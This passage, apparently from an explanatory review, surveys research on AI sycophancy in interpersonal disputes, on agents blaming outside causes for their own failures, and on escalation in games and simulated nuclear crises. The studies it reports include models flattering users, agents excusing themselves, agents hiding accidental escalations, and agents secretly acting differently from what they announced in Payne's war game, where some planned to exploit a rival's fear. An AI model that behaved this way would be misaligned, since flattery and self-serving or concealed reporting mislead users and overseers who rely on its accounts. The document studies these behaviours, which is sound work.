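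On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4o in 40%. The other seven, all versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek that anyone can download, did so in 49% to 68%.

Some of these double acquittals may be reasonable. The forum has a separate verdict for conflicts in which nobody is at fault, but the models could only answer guilty or not guilty. If mother and daughter had both behaved understandably, a model would have had to clear both.

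Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold stories had also lost important details. If the mother's version leaves out her insult, a model that clears her is not contradicting itself, because it is judging different facts. When Wang kept only the faithful retellings, the measured rate of moral sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial.

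It is also unclear whether models side with the user or with the story they are given. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer one of the parties. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed (67% and 68%). The models' longer replies changed much more. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o emotionally validated both narrators fell from 69% to 29%.

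A model may therefore comfort people because they are the ones asking, but clear them of blame mainly because it has only their account. Ben's story, even when told in the third person, still describes his months of work at length and his remark to the manager only briefly. Friends who hear only one side make the same mistake without any wish to flatter. To correct for it, a model would have to take into account that someone else could tell the story differently.

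### The same model in an app and through an API

Nearly all tests of sycophancy send questions through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use. Most people use an app or a website instead, where the company often adds its own instructions to the model. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 pairs of *ELEPHANT* stories, running each story once through the API and three times through the consumer app.

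| Model | Cleared both parties, API | Cleared both parties, app |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |

The three American models cleared both parties about twice as often in the app as through the API, while DeepSeek did so about half as often. Flaws in the retold stories could raise all of these rates, but they can't explain the differences between app and API, because the stories were the same. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The three app runs agreed 91.4% of the time on whether the model had cleared both parties, and the rate at which DeepSeek cleared both parties through the API rose to 88.9% when the researchers minimized the randomness in its answers.

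Klem and Peters suggest that the apps are instructed to be warm, which other research has linked to sycophancy, but they could not see the instructions. They also suggest that the DeepSeek app's judgments may be consistent because Chinese culture values social harmony. This is hard to accept, since the same company built the API version, which gave the least consistent judgments of all.

Reasoning step by step before answering may help, but the researchers had switched this off for DeepSeek in both settings. Wang compared two older DeepSeek models and found that R1, which reasons before it answers, cleared both parties in 49% of pairs, while V3, which does not, cleared both in 66%.

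Newer models are not clearly better. In tests through the API, Gemini's rate fell from 15% in 2025 (Cheng and colleagues) to 11% in spring 2026 (Klem and Peters). Over the same period, OpenAI's stayed at a little over 20%, Claude's rose from 15% to 22%, and DeepSeek's rose from 65% to 82%. The comparison is rough, because the later study used only some of the stories and the model versions did not always match closely. The figures also date quickly. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data, so they had to select the old one by hand.

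### What a chatbot's verdict does to a quarrel

If Anna and Ben both describe their quarrel to ChatGPT, each may hear that the other was in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Sycophantic answers made people surer they had been right and less willing to repair the conflict.

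A friend can have the same effect, but a friend often knows both parties. Cheng and colleagues point out in *ELEPHANT* that someone advising on a quarrel may consider how the advice will affect everyone involved, and may suggest an apology. Ben's friend at work might also have seen how upset Anna was. A chatbot has only Ben's account, and he can ask it again at any hour.

These experiments are about whether people feel justified. Anna is less likely to accept Ben's remark as fair repayment if a chatbot has told her that she did nothing wrong. But people who are unwilling to apologise don't necessarily retaliate, and feeling surer of being right doesn't mean thinking the harm was larger. A flattering chatbot could therefore prolong a quarrel without making either side retaliate more harshly.

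### Where in training a model learns to agree

Cheng and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in preference data, which records which answers raters chose. Among answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user and 58% gave indirect advice, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected ones. Raters had the same two preferences in a sample of 10,000 pairs from another dataset, but they did not favour answers that accepted the user's framing of the problem in either dataset.

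The leanings are small, although training on many thousands of comparisons might amplify them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this preference training matters. It tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Each model first learned to predict ordinary text, then trained on example questions and answers, and then on preferences.

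Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. On four of *ELEPHANT*'s measures combined, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after training on ordinary text, 74.5% after training on example answers, and 73.7% after preference training. OLMo 3 scored 52.9%, 83.9% and 87.9% at the same stages. Across the three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

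The two papers agree more than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. Yang and colleagues also found, using a measure taken from inside the models, that preferred answers were more sycophantic than rejected ones. The preferences favour flattery, but the model is already sycophantic by the time it is trained on them.

Raters' preferences may still have shaped the earlier stage. Many of the example answers came from more advanced models that had already been trained on preferences, so a small model could learn to please raters by copying those answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not trace it, because the companies that make the advanced models don't publish their training data.

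The results also give some support to the idea that models learn from one-sided text. The models usually accepted the user's framing of a problem, even before they were given any example answers. This makes sense for a program trained to continue text, since each paragraph of a story rarely contradicts the one before.

Neither paper traces moral sycophancy itself, because Cheng and colleagues did not include it in their analysis of preferences and Yang and colleagues left it out of their combined score. A model could learn to be warm at one stage of training and learn at another to tell both parties to a conflict that they are not at fault.

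### When the model is the one that failed

Actor-observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and the person for someone else's. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models for it in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, using 200 invented failures with no clear cause. For example, a program may run out of time because its code is faulty or because the server is slow. In half of the cases an agent was working for a person, and in the other half it was carrying out another agent's plan.

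Each model judged each failure twice, with instructions that cast it once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor. Everything else stayed the same, and the model had to blame either the agent or something outside it. The table shows how often the two verdicts differed. "Excused itself" means the model blamed outside causes when cast as the agent but blamed the agent when cast as the auditor, and "reversed" means the opposite.

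| Model | Human partner: excused itself | Human partner: reversed | Agent partner: excused itself | Agent partner: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |

Each figure is out of 100 cases. The reversed cases matter because models don't always give the same answer twice, and inconsistency alone would make them switch about as often in either direction. All six models excused themselves more often than they did the reverse, in both kinds of case.

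GPT-5.1 looks much fairer than the others when its partner is human, but possibly only because it tended not to blame people. It blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those 100 cases, leaving only six in which its verdicts could differ. When the partner was another agent, it excused itself in 23 cases, the same number as GPT-5.

Most of the models also excused themselves more often when the partner was an agent. If this holds outside invented cases, disputes between agents may be harder to settle than disputes between an agent and its user, because each agent will tend to excuse itself.

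However, nobody in this test had been harmed. The auditor was a bystander, so the results compare a perpetrator's view with an outsider's, and a victim's view might differ from both. The question was also about what caused the failure, not how much damage it did.

### Training a model to give one verdict

Li and colleagues also tried to remove the bias, using questions about financial reports and databases where the cause of a failure is known. A failure was the agent's own fault if it had the facts it needed and still answered wrongly, and had an outside cause if the agent never received those facts.

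Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained to write its explanation in three steps. It first gave the reaction that suited its role, then argued the other side and checked it against the evidence, and finally reached a verdict. The training examples came in pairs, one starting from the role of a defensive agent and the other from that of a critical reviewer, and both ended with the same verdict. A further round of training rewarded the model for naming the true cause.

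Before training, the model excused itself in 22.7% of the financial cases and 22.2% of the database cases. After training, it did so in 5.4% and 10.2%, and it named the true cause more often. Asking the untrained model to follow the three steps helped too, but only about half as much in the financial cases. The training also carried over to the invented failures, where the model excused itself in 11 cases with an agent partner, down from 29.

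The experiment's pre-training figures probably overstate the problem, because the model was instructed to be defensive in one role and critical in the other. After training, the model still changed its verdict with its role in 21.9% of the database cases. Fewer than half of those changes excused the model, so training removed its bias in its own favour more fully than its inconsistency.

### Models compared with people

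Li and colleagues did not test people, so their figures can't show whether models excuse themselves more than humans do. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*. They had 800 agents, all running on the model Llama 3.3 70B, play a two-player game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose how far to venture for food, and the pair went to the midpoint of their choices. Going further brought more food but a greater risk of being caught by a predator. After each round, the players divided the credit for the food or the blame for being caught.

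People claimed more credit than blame, by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents did the same by only 0.031. People who had chosen the riskier spot took a larger share of responsibility after a capture than after a success, while agents who had chosen it took a smaller share after a capture.

The agents still favoured themselves, so this result is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings, but it suggests that the bias can be weaker than the similar bias in people. However, the study tested only one model, and the researchers gave each agent a bold, neutral or cautious personality, which may have made its judgments more uniform. Both players also shared every loss, so a player who took too much risk was a victim as well as a perpetrator.

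### Asking an independent auditor

If agents excuse themselves, another model could decide who was at fault instead. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this with a simulated supply chain of six agents, each handling one step and filing a report. Arslan planted an error at one of the first five steps. An auditing model then read the reports, which could include an agent's own opinion about where the error began, and named the step responsible.

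The auditor mostly repeated what the agents had suggested. In one set of runs, with agents built on GPT-4.1 Mini, there were 59.5% of cases in which none of the agents named the right step. The auditor found the step in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 60.3% when it read the original documents instead. Deleting the line with the agents' suspicions raised its success to 45.2%. When the agents had been right, the same deletion lowered its success from 70.5% to 55.7%.

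One-sided stories on Reddit pose a similar problem. A model with no stake in a dispute can still reach a biased verdict if it has only the parties' accounts, and the parties' conclusions may mislead it more than their observations do.

Arslan's agents also constantly blamed the first step, which could look like self-protection. An agent at the fourth step that blames the first is blaming another agent, but it might do so even if its own work were not in question. To tell whether the agent is protecting itself, researchers need to compare how the same model assigns blame for the same failure from different positions, as Li and colleagues did.

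### Measuring harm to the model itself

These studies show that role affects how models assign blame, but none asked a model to judge the size of the same harm once as the victim and once as the perpetrator. They therefore leave open whether models show the magnitude gap itself.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to show a model a log of one agent deleting part of another agent's database and ask how many hours the repair will take. Researchers could use the same log in two runs, telling the model in one that the data was its own and in the other that it had deleted the data. Unlike ratings, the estimates in hours could be compared as a ratio. If the model estimated six hours as the victim and four as the perpetrator, and then tried to return an equal harm, its per-turn multiplier would be 1.5.

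To tell which estimate was wrong, the researchers would need to know how long the repair really takes. They should also ask the model to estimate it in the role of a bystander. They would need many different incidents, because a model's estimates vary from run to run and a few pairs could differ that much by chance.

A model that gives a higher estimate from the victim's side might only have learned that people who lose data complain about it, so the estimate wouldn't show that the model felt anything. Whatever the reason for the error, an agent that acts on its estimate would demand six hours' worth of compensation for four hours of damage.

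## Whether AI agents escalate when they retaliate

Suppose two AI agents share a queue for computing time, and one cancels ten of the other's jobs. If the second agent can cancel any number of jobs in return and cancels 14, its per-turn multiplier is 1.4. A test of escalation needs a provocation of known size and a choice of how hard to hit back, and this example has both. But the agent may have cancelled 14 jobs because it misjudged its loss, wanted to deter another attack, or wanted a shorter queue.

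A test therefore also needs to distinguish bias from strategy. The researchers could tell the agent that retaliating will gain it nothing and that it will never deal with the other agent again. If it still cancels 14 jobs, they could ask how many it lost. An agent that answers "ten" has counted correctly and chosen to cancel more jobs than it lost.

Most games researchers give AI agents have only two moves, as Axelrod's tournaments did. These games can show whether agents keep retaliating, but not whether their retaliation becomes more harmful.

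### A rival that suddenly overproduces

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a game with graded moves. Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro act as firms and choose how much to produce in each round. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x × (15 − x − y), so the more one firm produces, the less the other earns. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75. If each firm considers only its own profit, both end up producing 5.

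The agents began with an output of 5 and lowered it to 3.75 by the fifth round. In the sixth, the researchers forced the rival's output up to 5.625, and the agent raised its own to 5. When the researchers then cut the rival's output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

The agent raised its output by 1.25, two-thirds of the rival's increase of 1.875, but the two increases did equal harm when measured in profit. The rival's increase reduced the agent's profit by about 7 points, and the agent's smaller increase reduced the rival's profit by about 7 because the rival was selling more. Whether a response is proportionate can depend on the unit even when every number is exact, but the agent did not escalate by either measure.

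Very little of it was punishment. A firm interested only in its own profit would have answered 5.625 with about 4.7, and the agent went only 0.3 beyond that. Its return to cooperation is more striking, because a selfish firm would have answered 2.5 with 6.25. But Yao and colleagues show only one run of this test, and the prompt they print for a companion game tells agents to punish a rival who exploits them. If this agent had similar instructions, it may have just been following them.

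### Attacks that nobody provoked

An agent can also attack before anyone has harmed it. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the other did nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. The first attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate.

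Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In the basic version, where agents weren't told how long the game would last, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack, and 51 of those attacks came in the first round. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet never attacked in this version, and its stated reason was to test whether the two agents could cooperate.

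Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in an attack from 65% to 81%. Telling two agents there would be exactly ten rounds raised it to 100%, even for Sonnet. Many agents reasoned that an attack in the last round would benefit the attacker, so the other side would attack in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The agents attacked out of calculation and fear of being attacked first, and there was no earlier harm for them to misjudge.

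In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found another kind of unprovoked harm in a game with punishment. Four agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which paid 0.4 tokens to every player for each token in it. They could then pay one token to take three from another player. All the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

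In two of the model sizes, 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the players who had given the most to the pot received the most punishment in the first round. People sometimes punish generous players too, but they may be taking revenge for being punished by those players earlier, and in the first round no agent had been punished yet. In later rounds, how much punishment an agent received was almost uncorrelated with how much it dealt out next (−0.13 to 0.12).

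However, the agents may have had little chance to retaliate, since they never learned who had punished them. Teo also counted some unreadable answers as zero punishment, which could hide a weak link. The choice of target was also unstable, and the largest model punished players who gave little, as people more often do. Teo treats the whole result as needing replication.

### Strategies that models write in advance

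A model can also write a complete strategy before the game begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. They told the models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, some with a 10% chance that any given move would flip to its opposite.

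The table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies met. Steady cooperation earns 3. For the "scenario" strategies, the model first planned for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted the plan to the game.

| Model and prompt | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 2.99 | 2.07 |
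| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With errors, Claude's plain strategies scored below the 2.25 points that two strict tit-for-tat players would average, even though Claude had written them to be cooperative. GPT-4o's plain strategies scored above that average. Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude was better at allowing for accidents when reasoning about a realistic scenario. However, the strategies it wrote for the scenario earned less when there were no errors.

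Some of Claude's aggressive strategies could end a feud by trying cooperation again after several rounds in which both sides had defected, much like the rule that did well in Herrera and Kydd's tournament. Both models are now old, and the results are better evidence of how models plan for errors than of how current agents would react to one.

### Simulated wars

Simulated military crises give AI agents many more possible moves. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated significantly at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. The early escalation is hard to attribute to a cycle of retaliation because the nations had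 little time to harm each other first. However, some simulations involved invasions and cyberattacks that could have provoked it.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

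At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side did so, the other de-escalated in only four of the 28 cases that Payne counted (14%, though another passage gives 18%). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

However, a side that doesn't back down may have just repeated its last move instead of hitting back harder. Payne gives each action a score, but the scores only rank the actions and don't measure the harm they do. For example, all-out conventional war scores 100, while announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" scores 125. Dividing one side's score by the other's therefore wouldn't show how many times harder it hit back.

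The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so even an agent that judged proportion perfectly had a reason to go further than its rival.

GPT-5.2's behaviour looks much more like strategy than a fixed bias. When it played itself in a crisis without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond the nuclear announcement. If it had always returned more than it received, the level of escalation should have climbed. Its highest action had a median score of 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It won six of the eight deadline games but lost every open-ended game against another model. The deadline games used different crises, so time pressure may not be the only reason for the change.

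Some simulations produce less aggressive play. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crises based on real events. The models' choices were similar to people's in the first rounds but diverged later. Their stated reasons were mostly about stability and cooperation, and seldom about beating an adversary. Payne's models, by contrast, openly discussed dominance, in a game that rewarded it.

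### Which human errors an agent could inherit

An agent that learns from human text might pick up the errors that make human quarrels escalate, but it is unlikely to pick up sensory attenuation. An agent that reads "you lost 7 points" has no touch to predict, so it is more like the people who matched a force with a joystick.

Agents could still misjudge the size of a harm when it is described to them only in words. Payne's models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose to strike with several nuclear weapons and called this a "controlled but decisive matching move". This sounds like a perpetrator playing down the damage, but it is one remark, and training may have led the model to use careful language regardless of how much damage it expected.

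Misread intent could carry over to AI agents more easily. In Payne's game, nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the agent had chosen, and only the agent responsible knew that this was an accident. Rivals interpreted the 46 accidents as deliberate aggression. One of Claude's accidents, for example, led GPT-5.2 to write of Claude's "consistent escalation bias".

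Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. The evidence does not establish this, because the rivals could not tell an accident from a choice. Accidents affected about 7% of all actions, while Gemini went well beyond what it had announced 24% of the time. An agent that assumed such a move was deliberate would often have been right. A fairer test would show agents the same attack with and without evidence that it was an accident, as Dodge did with the broken puzzle.

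The models' forecasts are also only mixed evidence that agents escalate because they expect hostility. On Payne's scale, Gemini's forecasts overestimated its rivals' aggression by 55 points on average, while GPT-5.2's underestimated it by 43 points. Claude's were almost exactly right. Yet Gemini's actions were no more aggressive on average than Claude's.

One-sided memory is the easiest human error to build into an agent, because the developer decides what it remembers. Payne's agents saw a list of the rival's last five announcements and actions. They also kept a separate record of the times the rival had gone much further than it had announced, and this record faded by about 15% a turn. An agent could still see an old betrayal after the rival's more recent restraint had dropped off the list. Payne designed this to imitate human memory, so the results aren't evidence that models develop grudges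 on their own. Every game used this design, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the escalation.

If an agent also judges harm by its role, as models do when they assign blame, a one-sided record could make the error worse. To test this, two agents could play the same game twice, first with a shared, complete record and then with separate lists of each other's offences.

### Anger, national roles and reasons to forgive

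Developers can also give an agent an emotion or a side to defend. *Outraged AI* (2025) notes that models change their behaviour when a prompt gives them an explicit emotion. Its own experiments use a game in which an onlooker can pay to punish a player for treating another unfairly, and it concludes that models give more weight to emotion than to cost. This is some evidence that something like anger could make an agent harsher. But the onlooker is not the victim, so the game does not show whether an angry victim would return more harm than it received.

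The country a model advises can change how much escalation it recommends. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise a country in 76 crises, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied only the country within each crisis. Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often for North Korea than for any other country. Three models also chose these options more often when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

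The models' answers may reflect predictions of what North Korea would do, or an assumption that a weaker country needs to threaten more. Jensen and colleagues can't tell which. They also asked for only one decision at a time, so their results show how far a model would escalate in one step, but not whether two models would keep escalating against each other. Even these single decisions were unreliable, since a model asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

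In Payne's game, each model kept its own style whether it played the cautious leader or the dramatic, unpredictable one. In Teo's game, calling the penalty "punishment" in the prompt instead of a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect on how much agents gave to the pot.

Letting agents send each other messages had a clearer effect. In Chupilkin's two-player game, it cut the share of games that ended in an attack from 65% to 42.5%. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first round, before the agents had read any messages, so the prospect of talking seems to have mattered more than what they said, perhaps because it made cooperation look more likely to last.

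Messages help less if agents won't admit their mistakes. Payne's agents could make public statements and were prompted to consider revealing their accidents. None told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and some planned to exploit the fear it had caused. A system that automatically reported accidents to both sides would not depend on the agents to disclose them.
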